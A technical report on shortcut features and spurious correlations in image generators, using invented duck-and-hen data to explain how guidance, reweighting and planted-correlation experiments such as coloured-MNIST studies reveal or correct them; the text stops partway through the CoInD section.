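# Shortcut features in generative image models and how they are detected

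## What a shortcut is when a model makes images

A shortcut is a model's reliance on a feature that merely accompanied the thing its developers wanted it to learn. Most research on shortcuts concerns classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "cow" or "horse". An image generator does the reverse, producing a picture from a label or written prompt, but it learns from the same kind of photographs, in which ducks mostly sit on water. A generated picture of a duck on a pond therefore looks correct, but it doesn't show whether the word "duck" controls the bird, the pond, or only the two together.

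The *intended concept* is what the prompt or label should control, such as a duck. A *cue* is a feature that appeared with the intended concept in the training data without being part of it, such as water behind ducks. A *spurious correlation* is the statistical link between the two, which holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the model. A model has a *shortcut* when it relies on the cue instead of the intended concept. This reliance shows when someone separates the cue from the concept.

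### How image generators work

In this report, a "generator" is any model that produces images. Two designs matter for the research. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. One turns random numbers into images, and the other learns to distinguish those images from real photographs. After training, developers keep the image-making network, which produces an image in a single pass.

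To train a diffusion model, a program mixes random noise into a photograph and the network predicts that noise. Training minimizes the loss, which is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of many denoising steps. The original method needed about 1,000 steps, and a later one needs as few as 20, according to *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025). Stable Diffusion, a publicly released model that several of the studies below examine, runs this process on a compressed version of the image, which another network then expands into pixels.

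Unconditional generators take no instructions and produce more images like those in their training set. Others take a class label. Text-to-image models take a prompt, which a text encoder turns into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The vectors influence the image through cross-attention layers, which compute a weight for each word at each region of the unfinished image and pass information from the words to that region in proportion to the weights. The weights for a single word, laid out over the image, form a cross-attention map. Researchers have also tried to use these maps to detect shortcuts.

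Guidance is a sampling method that pushes the image further towards what the prompt implies than the plain model would go. At each step the program makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference. In the notation of Roos and colleagues, slightly simplified:

s̃(x; y) = s(x; y) + w · (s(x; y) − s(x; ∅))

Here x is the noisy image, y the prompt and ∅ an empty prompt, and s is the direction in which the image would become more probable. With w at zero the formula returns the plain model. Higher values typically give pictures that fit the prompt more closely and vary less. (Papers on "shortcut models", which jump from noise to image in one step or a few, use the word in an unrelated sense.)

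### Clever Hans and the watermark

Around 1900, a horse called Clever Hans seemed able to count. Samek and Müller recount in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that in about 90 percent of cases he got the right answer from the questioner's reaction. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that he could not answer when he could not see a human face. His name is now used for models that are right for the wrong reason.

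The standard example in image recognition also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses with high accuracy. The researchers computed heatmaps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to a decision. The neural network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's mostly marked the lower left corner of certain images, which contained a source tag, a kind of photographer's watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, and according to Samek and Müller, neither the organisers nor the participants of the competition noticed for years.

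Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, which weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision considerably but left the neural network's almost unchanged. They also pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the Fisher vector classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse". An *intervention* is an experiment like these, which changes an input or an internal activation while holding the rest fixed, to see whether the output changes. These interventions confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, which the heatmap alone would have left in doubt. The same team found that the neural network used a different shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the blue padding that the team's own preprocessing had added at the image borders.

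Accuracy figures can miss a shortcut when the test images follow the same pattern as the training images. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a toy task in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position, and all three score perfectly on new images that follow the same pattern. When the researchers moved the objects to other corners, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that a dataset's validation and test splits often contain the same spurious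 correlations as its training split. A model that relies on a shortcut can therefore still get a high average score on them.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts* defines shortcuts formally. In a task that maps input features to a target, some input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Any correlation between another feature and the target is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the purpose. Somebody who wants to sort bird pictures by habitat should use the background, and for that person the plumage is the spurious feature. A spurious correlation can also be real. The survey separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds living on water, from those created by how the data was collected, such as a photographer's tag on one class of picture.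 Both points matter for generators, because a model that draws a duck on a pond is reproducing a real correlation, and most people who ask for a duck will be happy with the pond.

### Why the idea changes for a generator

A classifier needs only enough information to choose between labels. It may pick "any feature that is sufficient to reliably discriminate", as Geirhos and colleagues put it, and ignore the rest of the picture. A generator needs the rest too, because it is trained to reproduce the whole picture, including the background.

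In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained diffusion models on labelled images and then used them as classifiers. They added noise to a test image, had the model remove it once under each candidate label, and chose the label with the smallest error. One of their tests used Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs most waterbirds with water and most landbirds with land. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, an ordinary classifier reached 32.2 percent accuracy and the generative one reached 79.4 percent. They argue that the generative loss forces the model to learn both the bird and the background, while an ordinary classifier can learn just the background. The result shows that such a model holds usable information about the bird, but they didn't test what it would draw if asked for a waterbird on land.

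Water behind a duck is therefore a sign that a generator was trained successfully. If nine in ten training ducks sat on water, a model that put half its ducks on land would have learned its data badly. A classifier's shortcut shows up when it mislabels a cow on a beach, but images generated from the prompt "a cow" contain no directly comparable error, because grass behind the cow fits that prompt. Lapuschkin's test also needs adapting, because a generator has no input photograph to cut the tag from. An experimenter can change only the prompt, the starting noise, the training data or the activations inside the model.

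Published findings are mixed on how strongly image generators tie cues to concepts. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that diffusion models can represent several visual cues independently even when the training data largely correlates them. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) reports that text-to-image models behave much like classifiers with shortcuts when a prompt contradicts a usual pairing. These findings are compatible because a model may keep one pair of features separate and fuse another. Each pair therefore has to be tested separately.

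### Three claims about one correlation

Writers on generated images often confuse three claims. A model may *reproduce* a correlation between a cue and a concept, so that the cue appears in its images about as often as in the training data. It may *exaggerate* the correlation, so that the cue appears more often. Or it may *use* the cue in place of the intended concept, and only this last claim describes a shortcut.

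An invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose a generator learns from 1,000 captioned photographs, divided like this:

| Training images (invented) | On water | On land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ducks | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Hens | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Nine ducks in ten sit on water. Of the birds on water, nine in ten are ducks, so the background predicts the bird exactly as well as the bird predicts the background. Now take two models that learned from these photographs, and ask each of them for 100 pictures per prompt:

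| Prompt | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| "a duck" | 90 ducks on water, 10 ducks on land | 90 ducks on water, 10 ducks on land |
| "a duck on land" | 100 ducks on land | 10 ducks on land, 90 hens on land |
| "a hen on water" | 100 hens on water | 10 hens on water, 90 ducks on water |

In Model A, the word "duck" determines the bird, and water is only the usual setting, which a prompt can override. In Model B, any setting named in the prompt determines the bird, even if the prompt says "duck". When the prompt names land, Model B draws nine hens for every duck, the same ratio as in the land photographs. Both models reproduce the correlation between bird and setting, but only Model B has the shortcut. Their outputs match for the prompt "a duck", so generating more pictures from that prompt would not help to tell them apart.

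A model can exaggerate a correlation without having a shortcut, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose Model A puts 99 out of 100 ducks on water when the prompt says only "a duck", but puts all 100 on land when asked to. It exaggerates the correlation but has no shortcut. Model B has the shortcut but doesn't exaggerate the correlation.

Given the prompt "a duck on land", a model might also produce ducks on water. This suggests a strong association between the word "duck" and water, because the prompt explicitly specified land. But a model that never followed instructions about the setting would produce the same images. An experimenter could check with an animal that appeared equally often on land and on water in the training data, perhaps geese. If the model puts geese on land when prompted but still puts ducks on water, the association between "duck" and water is the more likely cause.

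Evidence of this kind exists for released models, but its completeness varies. *Navigating Shortcuts* cites work in which text-to-image models linked poverty with dark skin even when the prompt asked for one without the other. Counting how often an unspecific prompt such as "a poor person" yields dark skin could show only that a model reproduces or exaggerates the association.

### Telling exaggeration from reproduction

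Even the modest claim that a model exaggerates needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can make most of the effect appear or vanish. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied how Stable Diffusion depicts 62 occupations. For each occupation they generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a/an [OCCUPATION]", and compared the share of women with the share in training images whose captions mentioned the occupation. Their measure of exaggeration is

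A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. A positive value means that the generated set lies further from an even split. (They left out occupations in which the imbalance changed direction.) The average came to 12.57 percentage points, which looks like considerable exaggeration.

Much of it came from the captions. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected: 68 percent of the captions for female mechanics named the gender, against 30 percent for male mechanics. A prompt that says only "mechanic" therefore resembles the captions of a subset with a smaller share of women. When the researchers compared the generated pictures only with training images whose captions resembled the prompts and did not mention gender, the figure fell to 4.35 points. When they used the training captions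 as prompts, it fell to 0.68.

The duck data can produce the same illusion. Suppose the 50 photographs of ducks on land are all captioned "a duck on land", because the photographer thought the setting worth mentioning, while the other 450 are captioned "a duck". A model that follows its captions will put every duck on water when the prompt is "a duck". The share of ducks on water then rises from 90 percent in the full set of 500 photographs to 100 percent in the model's images, but it was already 100 percent in the photographs captioned "a duck".

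Seshadri and colleagues also report a figure relevant to the separate question of use. When a caption named a gender, the generated person matched the gender in the training image 98.41 percent of the time, so the words for gender could control that feature even when the occupation was associated with the other gender. They did not measure whether the woman generated for "female mechanic" still looked like a mechanic, which is the half of the test that would reveal a shortcut like Model B's.

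Exaggeration by a model that takes no prompt cannot involve a shortcut, because there is no intended concept for a cue to replace. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) describes unconditional diffusion models trained on unequal numbers of handwritten sixes and nines. The base model came close to the training proportions, while deeper versions overproduced the more common digit. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) tracks how the frequency of attributes shifts between training images and generated ones. The shifts were larger for BigGAN, a GAN, than for diffusion models, although the two kinds of model scored about the same on the usual measures of image quality.

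The settings used to sample from a trained model can also affect how much it exaggerates a correlation. Roos and colleagues measure ρ, the share of images in which the concept appears with its usual companion. In the invented data ρ is 0.9, since 900 of the 1,000 photographs show a duck on water or a hen on land. They report that changing only the sampling settings could raise or lower ρ, both in small models with known correlations and in Stable Diffusion. They suspected guidance, among other settings, because they reasoned that it steers images towards the average member of a class. A measurement of exaggeration therefore applies to a model with particular sampling settings, and two teams can get different results from the same model if their settings differ.

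These counts also depend on who or what labels each picture. Human annotators can do it, but for thousands of images researchers mostly use a *judge model*, a separate classifier that may have shortcuts of its own. Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP to label gender. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found that CLIP rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a printed logo in the corner. A truck classifier built on CLIP dropped from 85.0 to 80.5 percent accuracy when the researchers inserted the logo into every image. If a judge relied on water in a comparable way, it would label Model A's correct pictures of ducks on land as hens, and the experimenter would mistake the judge's shortcut for one in the generator.

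### Which evidence can answer which question

To show that a model uses a cue, a study has to separate the cue from the concept, or intervene on the model and observe how the image changes. Only some of the methods in the following sections do either. In the table, *attribution* means assigning an output, or part of it, to the inputs or training images that contributed to it.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
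|---|---|
| Theory of training | Under what conditions would training favour a cue? |
| Planted correlations, which experimenters put into the training data on purpose | Does a model reproduce, exaggerate or use a link when the right answer is known? |
| Tests of released models' outputs | How often does the cue appear, and does it persist when the prompt excludes it? |
| Attention attribution, by means of cross-attention maps | Which regions of the picture draw on which words? |
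| Probes, small models trained to read a property such as depth from another model's internal activations | Does the generator hold information about the intended concept? |
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite activations as a few active features out of a large learned dictionary | Which internal features go with the cue, and does the picture change when someone alters them? |
| Tracing to training images | Which photographs contributed to the cue's appearance? |

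## What theory says about training and shortcuts

A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would draw ducks on water exactly as often as its training photographs show them there, and the word "duck" in a prompt would still determine which bird it drew. Theoretical work therefore attributes exaggerated correlations and shortcuts mainly to guidance and to the limits of real networks, which never reach the perfect minimum.

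### What the loss rewards

In symbols, the noisy version of a training photograph x₀ is

x_t = a_t · x₀ + b_t · ε

where ε is the random noise and t sets the noise level. As the noise gets heavier, a_t shrinks and b_t grows. With y for the prompt and ε_θ for the network's prediction, the loss is

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖² ]

Many combinations of photograph and noise could have produced the same noisy image, so the network cannot know ε exactly. With a squared error, the best guess is the average of all the possibilities, each weighted by its probability. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, write this ideal prediction as

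ε* = E[ ε | x_t, t, y ]

Dividing ε* by −b_t gives s, the direction in which the image becomes more probable. The guidance formula also uses s. Without guidance, a sampler that starts from noise and follows s exactly produces images distributed like the training images for that prompt, as Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*.

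For the prompt "a duck", that distribution is a sum over backgrounds b:

P(image | duck) = Σ_b P(b | duck) · P(image | duck, b)

In the invented photographs, where nine ducks in ten sit on water, this becomes

P(image | duck) = 0.9 · P(image | duck, water) + 0.1 · P(image | duck, land)

The background cue enters only through the weights, 0.9 for water and 0.1 for land. At each denoising step, the ideal prediction for "a duck" is likewise an average of the predictions for ducks on water and ducks on land, weighted by how probable each background is given the noisy image so far. At pure noise, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. As a shoreline or a meadow emerges, the weight for the matching background rises towards 1.

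Whether a perfect model could have a shortcut depends on the captions. If the 50 photographs of ducks on land are captioned "a duck on land", the ideal prediction for that prompt is an average over photographs of ducks, and a model that drew hens would have a higher loss. If every caption says only "a duck" or "a hen", the prompt "a duck on land" never occurs in training, and the loss doesn't constrain the response to it. So a model that draws hens for that prompt has either fallen short of the optimum or received a kind of prompt that training didn't cover. Even a model that makes large errors on ducks on land can have a low average loss, because they make up only 5 percent of the photographs.

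An image model that perfectly minimized its training loss on 1,000 photographs would generate only those photographs. Models produce new images because they don't reach this minimum, and the loss alone doesn't determine how they fall short of it.

### How guidance can exaggerate a cue

*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) reports that a conditional diffusion model trained on strongly correlated data learns and amplifies the correlation. The model generated images with guidance, which is one possible explanation for the amplification.

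Guidance is popular because it makes pictures much better. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the example of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model that draws pictures from ImageNet class labels. Its FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, fell from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 with a modest amount. The usual justification is Bayes' rule. The difference that guidance exaggerates points towards images that fit the prompt more distinctively. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) writes the resulting distribution as proportional to

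P(x | y) · [ P(x | y) / P(x) ]^(γ − 1)

Setting γ = 1 gives the plain model, so γ equals w + 1 in the guidance formula of the previous section. By Bayes' rule, this expression is proportional to P(x) · P(y | x)^γ. An image's weight therefore depends on how common the image is overall and how likely the prompt is given the image, and a larger γ gives the second factor more influence.

Consider an early denoising step at which the bird is still a blur and only the background is legible. This is an idealisation, but it makes the arithmetic simple. Half of the 1,000 invented photographs show water and half show land, so P(x) is the same for both. What remains is the probability of a duck given the background, which is 0.9 for water and 0.1 for land. The share of ducks on water becomes

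0.9^γ / (0.9^γ + 0.1^γ)

Ducks on land appear in 10 percent of pictures at γ = 1, 1.2 percent at γ = 2, and about 0.1 percent (one in 730) at γ = 3, although the network and its training data are the same.

The formula magnifies distinctive cues, which need not be the most common ones. If nine hens in ten also sat on water, the background would not help distinguish ducks from hens, and the share of ducks on water would stay at 90 percent for any γ. The effect also depends on the bird being hard to recognise. In a finished picture the duck is recognisable on either background, so P(duck | image) is close to 1 and raising it to a power barely changes it. Any exaggeration therefore has to arise while the image is still noisy, and later steps have to preserve it.

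An example in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) suggests that later denoising steps can reinforce an early error. With strong constant guidance and the prompt "a photo of four cups", an ambiguous dark region turned into a fifth cup early on, and later steps sharpened the extra cup instead of removing it. With weaker guidance at the start, the region faded and the picture had four cups. The example concerns counting, but a background that appears early could persist in the same way.

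Real guided sampling doesn't follow the formula exactly. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that neither of two standard samplers produces the formula's distribution when combined with guidance. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for two simple families of data. In both families, stronger guidance draws more samples from the edge of the range that fits the prompt. If the network's predictions contain any error, strong enough guidance pushes samples outside that range, which would explain the distorted pictures people get at high guidance settings.

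Pfrommer and colleagues worked out exactly what guidance does in a model where the images for one prompt form several clusters and the images without a prompt form a single broad one. Guidance magnifies the features that set each cluster apart from the overall average. It also concentrates samples around the picture that the guided model makes when the starting noise is zero. In their equations, the path to that picture starts towards the average of the clusters, weighted by their frequency. With nine ducks in ten on water, it would start towards water. This direction agrees with the duck calculation, but that calculation's figure of 99.9 percent is only an illustration.

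### Reweighting the training data

If rare combinations count for too little in the loss, an obvious remedy is to make them count for more. The standard weight for each training example is

weight = P(label) / P(label | cue)

Half of the photographs in the invented example show ducks, but only a tenth of those taken on land do, so each duck on land gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Each duck on water gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. The 50 ducks on land and the 450 ducks on water then each have a total weight of 250. The hens are weighted the same way, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

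The effect of reweighting depends on what the prompt contains. If it contains only the label, reweighting changes the optimum, and a perfect model would put half of its ducks on land. If it also contains the background, every photograph with the prompt "duck, land" has the same weight, so the ideal prediction for that prompt stays the same. Reweighting then helps only because real networks make errors, and errors on ducks on land now count for a quarter of the loss instead of a twentieth.

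Sakurai and Yamanishi work with label and cue together. Their method, DR-Diff, fine-tunes an existing model, which costs less than training a new one with weights. For each training example it replaces the true noise as the target with

target = base + η · weight · (ε − base)

where base is the existing model's prediction and η is a step size. They prove that this lowers the average error on a dataset without the correlation, as long as η times the largest weight stays below 2. With η = 1, a weight of 5 would overshoot the ideal prediction so far that the squared error would grow sixteenfold. They therefore capped the weights at 1.9.

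A drawback of the cap is that a network that learned these targets perfectly would improve more on ducks on water than on ducks on land, which is the opposite of what reweighting is meant to do. In the same idealised calculation, the weight of 1.9 for ducks on land leaves 81 percent of the original squared error, while the weight of 0.56 for ducks on water leaves about 20 percent. A briefly fine-tuned network may never learn the targets that well, so the benefit has to be measured in experiments.

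The theory also relies on two assumptions that are hard to meet with photographs. The first is that all the relevant cues are recorded. If ducks on land also tended to appear in evening light and nobody had noted the light, correcting for the background would not remove that link. The second is that every combination appears in the data. If there were no photographs of ducks on land, the weight would be 0.5 divided by zero, and there would be nothing to apply it to.

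Sakurai and Yamanishi tested DR-Diff on two synthetic datasets of 5,000 points each, one with two dimensions and one with ten. They measured how far the generated points lay from the true distribution for very rare combinations of label and cue. The table gives the median distances, where lower is better.

| Method | Causal Cluster (2 dimensions) | Swiss Roll (10 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion model | 0.734 | 4.785 |
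| The same with guidance | 1.555 | 4.080 |
| Trained from scratch with weights | 0.698 | 3.770 |
| DR-Diff | 0.719 | 3.661 |

DR-Diff matched weighted training after only 40 extra epochs, whereas training from scratch took 100 to 200. On the simpler dataset, neither method did much better than the standard model. Guidance doubled the error on that dataset, which Sakurai and Yamanishi attribute to a pull towards common combinations. It reduced the error on the other dataset, so its effect on rare combinations evidently depends on the data.

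The real-data tests of DR-Diff did not involve images. One used LSAC, a table of law students' records and bar exam results, and the other used Jigsaw, a collection of online comments converted into lists of numbers. Each test was run once and measured whether the generated data made a separate classifier fairer. On LSAC, DR-Diff reduced the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white students from 0.511 to 0.437, while duplicating difficult examples reduced it to 0.305. It is still unknown whether DR-Diff would help an image generator draw ducks on land.

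### Rules that networks learn only roughly

*Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies one way real networks fall short of the optimum. In an outdoor scene, the height of the sun determines the length of a shadow. A model might learn that shadows fall on the side away from the sun without learning how long they should be. This failure shows which parts of a correlation a network learns, but it differs from a shortcut because no prompt names an intended concept.

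Researchers made small synthetic images of a sun, a pole and its shadow, and three similar sets with rectangles, circles or squares. Each set had a coarse rule, such as sun and shadow on opposite sides of the pole, and a precise one, such as the correct shadow length. They trained a diffusion model without prompts on each set and generated 2,000 images from it. Between 25 and 42 percent of the images were unusable because an element was missing. Across all four sets, they found only one violation of a coarse rule. The generated images followed the precise rules less closely, with R² scores between 0.57 and 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. The training images scored close to 1.

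Only ten of the sun pictures came within 1 percent of the correct proportions. That test is strict, since the poles were about 6 to 13 pixels tall and being off by one pixel is an error of at least 8 percent. But the fit for the sun pictures stayed at about 0.85 even when the researchers trained for longer, used ten times as many images, doubled the resolution or switched to larger networks. Adding a classifier to steer sampling towards the precise rule raised the fit only to 0.90.

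Han and colleagues also prove a theorem about simplified images in which one patch contains a feature of strength ζ and another contains a different feature of strength 1 − ζ, so the two strengths always add up to 1. When a two-layer network is trained on these images with the denoising loss, its error in following this rule stays above a fixed positive amount wherever training settles. The theorem assumes that each patch has many more dimensions than the network has neurons per patch. For the simplest case, one linear neuron per patch, they show that the network finds both features but still gets their relationship wrong by a constant amount.

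The theorem depends heavily on the choice of network. Each patch has its own neurons, which receive no information from the other patches, so no amount of training could make the network take the strength of the first patch into account when it denoises the second. The ideal prediction that Han and colleagues derive satisfies the rule exactly, so the loss alone cannot be at fault, although they conclude that the denoising objective is incompatible with precise rules. The networks in their experiments do pass information between distant parts of an image, so the theorem doesn't explain why those networks failed.

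The evidence from released models is more anecdotal. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux.1 Dev drew palaces whose shadows pointed the wrong way and sunflowers that didn't face the sun. A toy lion's reflection faced the camera just as the toy did. For a further group of models, the researchers generated five images per scenario and picked out the unreasonable ones by hand. These pictures show that such errors occur, but not how often. Standard quality scores can miss the problem. FID compares only averages and covariances, and Han and colleagues construct two distributions whose features are related in different ways but whose FID is a perfect 0.

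### Whether modelling the whole image prevents shortcuts

Li and colleagues argue that generative classifiers are less likely to rely on shortcuts. Once an ordinary classifier learns to recognise waterbirds by the water, its loss on most photographs is close to zero, so they barely change the network any more. A generative model keeps learning from these photographs because its loss also depends on how well it models the bird.

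A test of this explanation on CivilComments, a benchmark of online comments, measured how strongly each training example still changed the model. The effect of typical examples quickly vanished for the ordinary classifier, but for the generative one it stayed about the same for typical and atypical examples, and even grew slightly. Another possible explanation was that learning to predict the text simply gives a model better features. But adding that task to an ordinary classifier gave 35.4 percent accuracy on the worst group, against 35.7 without it, while the generative classifier reached 61.4 percent.

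Besides Waterbirds, they used four benchmarks on which shortcuts hurt accuracy. The figures below show percentage accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy or, for Camelyon17, on images from a new hospital. "Best alternative" is the best of three methods designed to counter spurious correlations, none of which received labels for the cue.

| Benchmark | Ordinary classifier | Best alternative | Generative classifier |
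|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic text) | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The advantage is consistent, but its size varies. On CelebA it is half a point over the best alternative. On CivilComments, the generative classifier's overall accuracy was 79.8 percent, compared with 90.6 percent for the ordinary classifier.

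A generative classifier can still rely on a spurious cue. Given a picture of a bird on land, it compares how probable the picture is for "duck" and for "hen". In the invented data, land is nine times as common in pictures of hens as in pictures of ducks, so the classifier chooses "duck" only if the bird's appearance is more than nine times as probable for a duck as for a hen. The more ducks vary in appearance, the harder it is for a duck to meet that threshold. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy problem with one reliable feature and one spurious feature that was right 90 percent of the time. When the reliable feature varied little, a simple generative method put almost no weight on the spurious one after as few as 16 examples, while an ordinary method needed thousands. When they made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the ordinary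 one on both typical and atypical cases.

These results are about classifying images and apply only partly to generating them. A generative classifier can rank the correct label above the others even if the images it generates are poor. On CelebA, the generative classifier reached 90 percent accuracy while its generated faces still had obvious flaws. Li and colleagues also describe a way to separate the two abilities completely, by mixing a generative classifier with an unrelated source of images in the same way for every label. If the labels are equally common, their ranking doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same even when 99 percent of the generated images come from the unrelated source.

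They did find some evidence in the generated images. Few men in CelebA are blond, so a model could easily learn to associate blond hair with women. When they generated images from the same noise at successive stages of training, the model eventually produced a blond man, which they interpret as a weakening of that association. But one starting point can't show how often this happens, and the prompt named only one of the two features.

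That last limitation also affects the benchmarks. Models A and B from the duck example produce the same pictures for "a duck". Suppose they also produce the same pictures for "a hen". A classifier built from those two prompts would then be identical for both models and would recognise ducks on land correctly, but model B would still draw mostly hens when asked for a duck on land.

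## Experiments with planted or known correlations

For most released models, nobody outside the developer knows how many of the training photographs of ducks showed water. Even when the data is public, the answer depends on which captions a researcher counts, as Seshadri and colleagues found with occupations. Researchers who plant a correlation avoid this uncertainty because they choose the proportions themselves. They can also leave a combination out of the training data, or train a second model on similar images without the correlation. If only the model trained on correlated images makes mistakes, the correlation is very probably the cause. Planting a correlation is the strongest test of a claim about shortcuts because the researchers change the training data itself.

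Other experiments use a correlation that researchers have measured in existing data, such as the link between blond hair and gender in a labelled set of celebrity photographs. The baseline is known here too, but other features may vary along with the measured ones.

### Coloured digits with missing pairs

Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, trained small diffusion models on coloured versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image showed one of ten digits in one of ten colours, and the model received the digit and the colour as two separate labels. They paired digits with colours in three ways:

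- With *uniform coverage*, every digit appeared equally often in every colour.
- With *non-uniform coverage*, every pair occurred, but each digit had two usual colours that made up about 25 percent of its images each. The other eight colours made up about 6 percent each.
- With *partial coverage*, each digit appeared only in its usual colours. There were two of these for every digit except 9, which had one, so the model saw 19 of the 100 possible pairs.

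After training, the researchers asked for particular pairs in two ways. They either gave the model both labels together, or combined the predictions that it made for each label separately:

s(x; digit) + s(x; colour) − s(x; ∅)

The symbols are the same as in the guidance formula. This combination assumes that the digit and the colour are independent once the image is known. It also allows requests such as "a 4 that is neither green nor pink", for which the program subtracts the predictions for green and pink.

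The *conformity score* is the percentage of generated images in which a judge model detects everything the request specified. The judge, trained on all 100 digit-colour pairs, identified 98.93 percent of digits and 100 percent of colours correctly. When the generator's training data covers only some of the pairs, the score counts only the 81 missing pairs.

Gaudi and colleagues also used the model as a classifier, much as Li and colleagues did. They compared its probability for each pair of digit and colour with the product of its separate probabilities for the digit and the colour. The two are equal if the model treats digit and colour as independent. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures the difference between them and is zero when they match exactly.

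| Measure | Uniform coverage | Non-uniform coverage | Partial coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity, both labels together | 99.98 | 99.98 | 33.14 |
| Conformity, labels combined separately | 98.15 | 86.10 | 7.40 |
| Divergence | 0.16 | 0.30 | 2.75 |

(A standard Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions cannot exceed 1 bit, so the value of 2.75 must be on some other scale. The figures are still useful for comparing the three models with each other.)

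Giving the model both labels together comes closest to a test for shortcuts, because the request can pair a digit with an unusual colour. With non-uniform coverage, the model drew these pairs with almost perfect accuracy, just as Model A in the duck example puts ducks on land when asked. A correlation in the training data therefore doesn't have to produce a shortcut. This correlation was fairly mild, though, because half of each digit's images had an unusual colour, whereas only one duck in ten was on land.

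With partial coverage, conformity fell to 33.14 percent, so about a third of the images were right even though the model had never seen any of these pairs. The score doesn't show what went wrong in the rest. Suppose the model had seen 4s only in green and 9s only in red, and was asked for a green 9. A green 4 would suggest that the colour had replaced the digit, as the setting replaces the bird in Model B. A red 9 would suggest that the digit had replaced the colour, and an unreadable smear would suggest neither. All three would lower the score equally. *Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025), a workshop version of the same study, defines spuriousness in a generator by its ability to combine attributes faithfully. This definition covers all three failures, so it is broader than the concept of a shortcut.

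The low scores for labels combined separately have a different cause, a conflict between the predictions for digit and colour. With partial coverage, the prediction for "4" pulls the image towards 4s in their two usual colours, while the prediction for some other colour pulls it towards the digits that usually had that colour, and no training image satisfies both. A model that had learned the training data perfectly would produce the same conflict, so the 7.40 percent mostly reflects the data and the formula. Gaudi and colleagues make a similar argument in their proofs. The model learns how 4s were coloured in the training data, but the formula requires a prediction of how they would be coloured if digit and colour varied independently.

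The model trained with uniform coverage serves as a control because its data contained no correlation to learn. Its conformity was still slightly lower for labels combined separately, and its divergence was above zero. Gaudi and colleagues conclude that diffusion models violate independence even under ideal conditions. Small errors in the network or in sampling could also produce such a gap, and they would affect the other two models too. Only the amount by which those models' failures exceed the control's can be attributed to the planted correlation.

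Another measurement shows that a model can exaggerate a colour imbalance in its training data without relying on a shortcut. The researchers prompted the model with non-uniform coverage for a 4 without naming a colour, and measured the variety of colours as entropy. Ten equally common colours would give 3.32 bits, and the planted proportions give 3.0 bits. The plain model's images reached only 1.71 bits, so they were concentrated in a few colours more heavily than the training data was. Yet the model followed the colour label almost perfectly when given one.

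### What an independence penalty recovered

CoInD, the method that Gaudi and colleagues propose, adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = ‖ s(x; digit, colour) − s(x; digit) − s(x; colour) + s(x; ∅) ‖²

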